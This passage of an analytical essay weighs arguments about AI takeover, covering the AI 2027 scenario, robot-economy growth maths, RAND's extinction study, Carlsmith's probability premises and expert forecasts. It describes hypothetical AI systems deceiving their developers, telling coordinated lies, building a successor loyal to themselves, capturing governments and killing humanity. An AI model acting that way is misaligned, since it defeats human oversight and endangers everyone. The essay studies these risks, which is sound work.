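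Marcus also grants superintelligence and a motive for the sake of argument, and even supposes that nobody can unplug the machines. Still, he has never seen anyone explain "with nuance and sophistication" how the machines would then cause human extinction. The best attempt he knows is in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which he finds weak and unconvincing on this point. He adds that people who predict a war between machines and humans seem to know nothing about how war works, and that they underestimate humanity.

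The war in Afghanistan gives his view some support. The United States had far more money and better weapons than the Taliban and fought them for twenty years, but the Taliban were back in power when it left in 2021. It could win almost any battle but could not control the country. However, American forces accepted legal and moral limits on what they did, and they could go home when the war no longer seemed worth fighting. A misaligned AI might not accept any limits, and it might have nowhere to retreat to.

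I think the grandmaster analogy only partly answers Marcus. Its supporters will reply that he is asking for the moves, which nobody can give him.

We can trust Carlsen to find a win from the normal starting position because we know that wins exist there, but none exist when he has only a king. So Marcus can fairly ask for evidence that some plan would work, though not for the specific plan an AI would choose.

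### The timetable of *AI 2027*

The most detailed attempt to describe such a plan comes from Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the near future. They also compare their task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. But they thought the project would lose much of its value if they just asserted that the AI finds a way to win, so they wrote out the moves. The story follows OpenBrain, an imaginary American company, and has two endings. The one that Kaveh attacks goes like this:

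- **Autumn 2027:** OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its best AI is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, and the AI designs a successor that is loyal to it instead of to people.
- **December 2027:** The successor becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials. It could attempt a coup but doesn't, because people could probably still pull the plug.
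- **2028:** America and China set up special economic zones where AI directs the building of factories. By the end of the year, the factories make a million robots a month.
- **2029:** The American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, negotiate a peace treaty. It replaces them with a single AI that secretly serves their goals.
- **2030:** The robot economy runs out of room, and in the middle of the year the AI kills nearly everyone.

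People probably have their last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027. By then, hardly any of the new robots have been built, and the deaths are two and a half years away. The takeover in this story is therefore mostly political and comes well before the feats of industry and coordination that Kaveh finds unbelievable.

The political part doesn't require extraordinary cleverness either. According to a note in the web version of *AI 2027*, the story would make sense even if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In the story, important people already want to believe the AI is trustworthy, and they also have to worry about China, the voters and the economy.

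In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that the AI's copies use to coordinate, questions the copies separately, and catches them telling contradictory lies. It then shuts the AI down. The AI is already much better than people at AI research, but it loses because people control the computers it runs on. It would have won if two committee members had voted differently.

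The authors never meant the dates to be exact. They explained in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that their organisation, the AI Futures Project, updated its forecast on 10 November 2026. It now expects that sometime in 2027 an AI will be able to match an AI company's employees at research. The software half of the timetable has therefore held up fairly well, but nobody has yet been able to test the industrial half.

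### Can an industrial economy double in a year?

*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, describes two kinds of bottleneck that sceptics expect. Some, such as scarce computing power, slow AI research. Others, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory, slow the use of AI in the economy. In *AI 2027*, the AI deals with the two kinds one after the other. It first becomes superintelligent inside data centres, where it doesn't need new factories, and then turns to the physical economy.

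The scenario assumes that the robot economy would double in about a year if it had to supply itself, and faster while it could trade with people. The world economy takes about twenty years to double, and China's has sometimes doubled in less than ten. Kokotajlo and colleagues justify the much faster figure by pointing out that a modern car factory takes less than a year to produce cars weighing about as much as the factory itself. But a car factory mostly assembles parts that other companies make. An economy that copied itself would also have to copy those suppliers and the mines, power stations and chip plants they depend on.

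Industrial projects vary widely in how long they take. Tesla started building its Shanghai factory in January 2019 and delivered the first cars from it that December. Ford began work on its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and was making a bomber an hour by 1944. The chipmaker TSMC started its first Arizona plant in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. A new mine commonly takes more than 15 years from the discovery of the ore to the first production. A factory in a year is realistic when the suppliers already exist, as they did in Shanghai. Chips and metals take longer, and once the robot economy has used up what it can buy from people, it can grow only as fast as the supply of its scarcest input.

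An AI would also need factories to build the first million robots a month. In the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues note that America builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. They project a million a month a few months later. They admit that no past conversion went this fast, but reply that superintelligences would be managing this one, with an AI on the phone to every worker and supplier. They also cite, with "a massive grain of salt", a remark by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time. Good management probably could save a lot of time, because builders spend much of it waiting for permits, decisions and late deliveries, but it would save less on mining and shipping.

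A rough calculation shows how much depends on the doubling time. Suppose factories are making a million robots a month at the end of 2028, production then grows steadily, and no robot ever wears out. If production doubles every *D* years, the number of robots they make in the next *t* years is:

12 million × (*D* / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*D*) − 1)

A billion robots running around the clock would work as many hours as 4.2 billion people working 40-hour weeks, a little more than the world's workforce.

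| Production doubles every | Robots made by mid-2030 | Billionth robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 billion | 2030 |
| 6 months | 61 million | 2032 |
| 1 year | 32 million | 2034 |
| 5 years | 20 million | 2047 |
| 20 years | 18 million | 2068 |

With a doubling time of one year, there would be only about one robot for every 250 people when the AI decides to kill everyone. That seems far too few to fill large parts of the ocean with industry, as the story requires, or to do all the work that people had been doing. To reach a billion robots by then, production would have to double about every two months. The web version suggests that doubling times might eventually fall to weeks, since some plants and insects reproduce that fast, but plants and insects don't need chip factories to reproduce.

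Kaveh is therefore probably right that 2030 is too early, at least on the scenario's own starting figures. There is less reason for comfort about later dates, because the table shows that people gain only thirteen years if production doubles every five years instead of every year.

### Is intelligence the same thing as power?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the idea that greater intelligence brings greater control over the world. In their view, what matters is power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Human brains have changed very little in thousands of years, but technology has enormously increased human power. They see AI as another technology that makes the people who use it more powerful.

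"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean that AI will spread through the economy only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since the paper counts electricity and the internet as normal too. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their factories around them. A much better motor wouldn't have made the redesign much quicker.

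This matters for takeover because an AI would have to get its power from people, who might not hand it over. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to try an AI on unimportant tasks before trusting it with important ones, so an AI that pursued its goals destructively would fail long before it controlled anything dangerous. That is a good reason not to worry much about a clumsy AI, but a weaker reason not to worry about one that behaves well *in order to* gain trust. The AI in *AI 2027* gets nearly all its power this way.

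*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. In the robot calculation, for example, the economy that doubles every year has made only 12 million more robots by mid-2030 than the one that doubles every five years. People could easily mistake one economy for the other at that point, although the first is four years from having a billion robots and the second is seventeen years from it.

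### RAND's study of extinction

Vermeer's team at RAND did roughly what Marcus asks for, and looked at whether an AI had any way to win. As Vermeer explained in Scientific American, their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They tested it against nuclear war, disease and climate change.

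Nuclear war fitted the hypothesis. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, and the team concluded that even if an AI launched them all, some people would most likely survive and could rebuild the species. Disease fitted less well, and the team judged it a plausible extinction threat. Speeding up ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, because people would move to places that were still habitable. The team couldn't rule out extinction through geoengineering (deliberate, large-scale interference with the climate), but this would take a great deal of industry and be hard to hide.

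The AI would need to have extinction as its objective, as well as physical control, secret human help and a way to survive without people. The Sociable, a technology news site, summarised the conditions as an aim that somebody programs into the AI, access to critical systems, and the power to make decisions. By this summary, people would have to supply most of what the AI needs.

The study partly answers Marcus. People with no stake in the doomers' case looked for ways an AI could win, expected to find none, and couldn't rule out two of the three they examined. But that falls far short of showing that either would work. The problem of the robots also returns, because an AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own power supply would not survive either.

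### What if the AI only wants control?

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the study left out the most important step, which is an AI gaining control of humanity. After that, the AI could cause extinction by much simpler means. It would have no need to hurry, because people would probably never regain control and it would have billions of years to do whatever it wanted.

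This reply answers every objection that relies on a deadline. If hauling the materials across the globe takes thirty years, the AI can wait. But the reply works only if the AI stays in control, and during those years it would depend on human miners, drivers and electricians. In the table, it would need them for about six years if production doubled every year, and for about eighteen if it doubled every five years. They could go on strike, sabotage the machines or build a rival AI. The AI could work within physical limits, but it would have to keep billions of people cooperating, or at least too frightened or too comfortable to stop.

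People might cooperate willingly if they didn't know what they were building. In *AI 2027*, they build the robot economy openly. Investors put in trillions of dollars, workers come for the high wages, and generals want the weapons. The AI doesn't need to duplicate the world's supply chains because it can order from the existing ones. It has to hide only its intentions, which is much easier than hiding thousands of factories. Kaveh's point about detection is a good objection to a takeover by a secret army, but a much weaker one if governments have paid for the army.

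However, a public build-up gives people years to change their minds. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, the robot economy is polluting the planet and spreading into places where people live by 2030, and they acknowledge that this would have met resistance earlier. It meets none in 2030 because the AI has by then completely captured governments and the media. Whether a reader accepts the ending therefore depends more on whether they believe an AI could achieve that capture than on how fast they think factories can be built.

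If the AI is only trying to take control, Marcus's question about annihilation no longer matters much, but his complaint about war still does. An AI that seized power openly would have to hold it against people who fought back, and it would need human soldiers and police until it had enough robots. It could still lose, as the Taliban's opponents did despite having plenty of both soldiers and police. An AI that people had voluntarily put in charge might never have to fight such a war.

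The physical objections are strongest against the shortest forecasts. Wennerberg quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wrote in November 2026 that there was a "maybe 20%" chance of misaligned AI disrupting ordinary life within a year. He counted people being dead or enslaved as disruption, but also collateral damage, such as a major war. No robot economy could exist by then. An AI that acted so soon could do terrible damage with the machines people already have, but it would need people to keep its computers running.

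## How likely is a takeover if every step must hold?

Shlegeris's "maybe 20%" is one figure for a whole series of events. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the events one at a time. In this report for Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk, he split the danger into six premises about the years up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

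1. People will be able to build, at a price they can afford, AI that has advanced abilities, makes plans and understands what power would let it do (65 percent).
2. They will have strong incentives to build it (80 percent).
3. It will be much harder to build a version that doesn't seek power in unintended ways than one that does but still looks attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of the systems people use will seek power in unintended ways and do, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage between them (65 percent).
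5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40 percent).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be (95 percent).

Together they give:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith's argument needs every premise to hold, and he first put the probability of that at about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He also warned against relying on the exact figures. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his own best guess moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood.

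He most doubts the third and fifth premises. An AI has to behave well only in the situations it meets, which may be easier to arrange than good behaviour in every possible situation. A trillion dollars in damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, so people could survive it and then get the problem under control.

None of the premises is about a single mind that can outwit humanity. The AI in the first premise has to beat the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It can consist of many smaller systems, and Carlsmith says it doesn't have to be AGI or a superintelligence. He also distinguishes outperforming the best individual workers from outperforming well-equipped organisations. In the fifth premise, AI systems do have to get the better of humanity as a whole, but they can do it collectively, and partly by peaceful means such as selling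 useful services.

Carlsmith wrote before ChatGPT existed. AI agents now plan their own work and break into computer networks, so a reader might consider the first two premises almost settled. If both are certain and the other figures stay the same, the overall probability rises to about 10 percent.

### Where the estimates diverge

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) to estimate the probabilities of the same premises. Carlsmith published their figures from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Soares had already given off-the-cuff numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

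| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build it | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| 4. Harmful power-seeking | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| **Premises 1–5 multiplied** | **5.4%** | **0.5%** | **69%** |
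| **All six multiplied** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** | **69%** |

A takeover requires only the first five premises to be true, since the sixth is about how bad the result would be. Carlsmith considers the sixth mostly a matter of ethics, and was less inclined to defer to the forecasters on it.

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 21 percent. But given those premises, their figures imply about a 1 percent chance that AI goes on to disempower humanity, while Carlsmith's imply 26 percent and Soares's imply 90 percent. These forecasts therefore differ mainly over whether people could contain a power-seeking AI, and much less over whether anyone will build one.

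Soares is so confident partly because he has a more capable AI in mind. He worries about systems that can think deeply enough to design, for example, tiny machines that enter everyone's bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. He expects that few AIs could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone. Carlsmith replied that without such technology, it is harder to explain how an AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it can't hack into everything. Soares's 95 percent for the fifth premise applies to something close to superintelligence, while Carlsmith's 40 percent also covers much weaker systems.

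Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about how people would react to a disaster that fell short of takeover. Soares called COVID-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban the riskiest virus research. Carlsmith pointed to the strong reactions to much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, countries might even threaten to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares agreed that this might be enough but didn't expect such a convenient warning.

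### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Soares objected to the method as well as the numbers, arguing that people who want to sound reasonable tend to give each step a moderate probability. If every step gets about 50 percent, a three-step argument ends at 12.5 percent and a six-step argument at 1.6 percent, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two. Soares found the same tendency in his own estimates, which came to 77 percent for a three-step version of the argument and 69 percent for the six-step version.

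The superforecasters' answers fit this pattern. When they estimated the overall risk directly, they said 1 percent, which is about five times what their separate figures imply. (Multiplying the medians of a group doesn't always give the group's median answer, so this isn't proof that anyone was inconsistent.)

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the problem with a failed prediction. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance at each stage, and so at most 2 percent overall. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 75 percent. According to Arbital, a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015, and the likelier mistake was not considering how much passing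 four stages would reveal about Trump's chances at the other two.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose an AI must get past three safeguards. In a careless world, each safeguard has a 90 percent chance of failing, and in a careful world only 10 percent. If we think the two worlds are equally likely, each safeguard has a 50 percent chance of failing, and multiplying these gives 12.5 percent. But the real chance that all three fail is:

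0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.365

The first failure is evidence that the world is careless, which raises the chance of a second failure to 82 percent. A second failure is further evidence and raises the chance of a third to 89 percent. Multiplying 50, 82 and 89 percent gives the right answer. Multiplication works as long as each probability takes the earlier steps into account.

Carlsmith tried to account for the links between premises, and he admits that this is hard. He said he was considering a higher figure for the fifth premise, because a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage is also more likely to lose control. But he rejects the idea that splitting up an argument is always misleading. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you does require several unlikely events. He thinks the case for catastrophe has at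 least three separate parts: AI arrives, alignment is hard, and people fail to cope.

Soares showed that one can also reverse the argument. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and are competent. Someone might assign these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three, but his own list should face the same test. The gradual handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe ends in human disempowerment without meeting his fourth premise, because it involves no AI that seeks power. Carlsmith accepted that his total was a lower bound, though he thought the power-seeking scenarios he had left out would add only a percentage point or two.

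### When a good story makes things worse

A long argument can also seem *more* likely than it is. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky described an experiment in which 68 percent of subjects thought Ronald Reagan was more likely to carry out two policies than to carry out a particular one of them, whether or not he did the other. This can't be right, because carrying out both policies includes carrying out that one. The extra detail made the prediction easier to imagine, and people mistook this for probability.

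Detailed takeover scenarios carry the same risk. If a story contains 20 independent details and each is 90 percent likely, the whole story has only a 12 percent chance of coming true. Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027* contains far more than 20 details, down to the votes on a committee. The story's vividness is not a good reason to believe in takeover. It almost certainly won't happen exactly as written, but it would be a mistake to dismiss takeover for that reason, because AI might take over in some other way.

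### When only one route has to work

A disjunctive argument needs only one of several routes to succeed. Suppose that AI could take over by escaping, by force of numbers or after a voluntary handover, with chances of 5, 3 and 4 percent. These figures are purely illustrative. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 0.115

The chance that at least one of the three routes leads to a takeover is about 11.5 percent, more than twice the chance of the most likely route alone. Even if someone showed that one route was impossible, the other two would remain.

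But the routes probably aren't independent. Suppose none of them can work unless AI is badly misaligned, which has a 10 percent chance. If it is, the routes have chances of 50, 30 and 40 percent. Each still has the same overall chance as before, but now the chance that at least one succeeds is:

0.10 × (1 − 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.079

So the total falls to 7.9 percent. If the two less likely routes could work only when the likeliest one did, it would fall to 5 percent. Correlation therefore lowers the total when any one route is enough, though it raised the total in the example of the three safeguards.

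*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that people can inflate an outcome's probability by listing many routes to it and slightly overestimating each. Ten independent routes at 5 percent each give a 40 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and 20 give 64 percent. Anyone who is reluctant to give a far-fetched idea less than 5 percent can reach almost any total by thinking of more such ideas.

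Takeover arguments describe several routes to a takeover, each with several steps. Better alignment would make most of these routes less likely, while a rule that stops companies from putting AI in charge of power grids would mainly block one.

### What do people actually disagree about?

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) is a study of how people argue about AI in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview series, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently broke down what the guests said into conclusions and premises, and a third combined the results. This produced 1,943 conclusions, typically with five premises each. For 76 percent of the conclusions, the models had to infer at least one premise that the guest had left unstated.

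The guests reached 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Koçak and colleagues compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which made 9,182 pairs, and judged that the two arguments contradicted each other in 7,526 of them. They then traced each contradiction to its root disagreements, those that didn't depend on any other.

About 40 percent of the roots concerned what causes what, 26 percent concerned forecasts, 19 percent concerned current facts, and 11 percent concerned values. Current facts made up a larger share of the premises, at 39 percent. The optimists argued most often that nobody has a credible near-term path to superintelligence, while the pessimists argued most often that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans.

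One of the study's examples compares the AI researcher Yann LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation by hostile AIs, as spam filters block spam, and expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and says that existential risks allow no second chance. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how gradually AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Carlsmith and the superforecasters are divided over similar questions.

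The example also exposes a weakness in the method, because LeCun and Yampolskiy could both be right. LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, but people manage many risks without a guarantee. Podcast guests also aren't a representative sample of experts. The extraction of arguments seems reliable, though, since two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 they checked.

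Longer discussion doesn't seem to bring people much closer to agreement. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together people who were worried about AI and people who weren't. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart, and neither side moved much towards the other. They agreed more about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of AI severely harming humanity and the worried group gave 40 percent. Much of their disagreement may therefore be about when AI could cause harm.

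### Forecasts from 2022 to 2026

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the same institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields to predict global risks and try to persuade one another. The newest comparable figures are the predictions that the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel made in May and June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The panel had 339 experts when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

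| Forecasters | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2022 | The same | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | 10% |

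"Rapid" here means that by 2030, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks. Even in that scenario, the median expert saw only a 5 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2050. Hubinger's estimate for the next decade is much higher, although it is for the death of everyone.

None of these surveys measures the probability of takeover. The tournament and the panel counted deaths, which excludes a bloodless takeover but includes a deadly accident. The 2023 survey included disempowerment but combined it with extinction.

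The answers also depend heavily on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 AI researchers who answered that version of the 2023 question gave a mean of 16.2 percent, over three times their median, because some gave very high figures. The audience at a Harvard event about AI risk gave a median of around 50 percent to a similar question before the event began. People who attend such events are probably more worried than most. But experts can also be unworried for poor reasons. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned.

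The wording of a question can affect estimates even more. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave a percentage put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, while people who answered as "1 in X" gave a figure about 750,000 times smaller. The two versions included different example probabilities, which may explain some of the gap. Either way, many people clearly had no settled estimate.

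Forecasters' track records so far don't show whose estimate of the danger to believe. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 tournament questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. This makes the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk somewhat harder to trust. But across all 38 questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who predicted well in the short run were no more or less worried about the long run than people who predicted badly.
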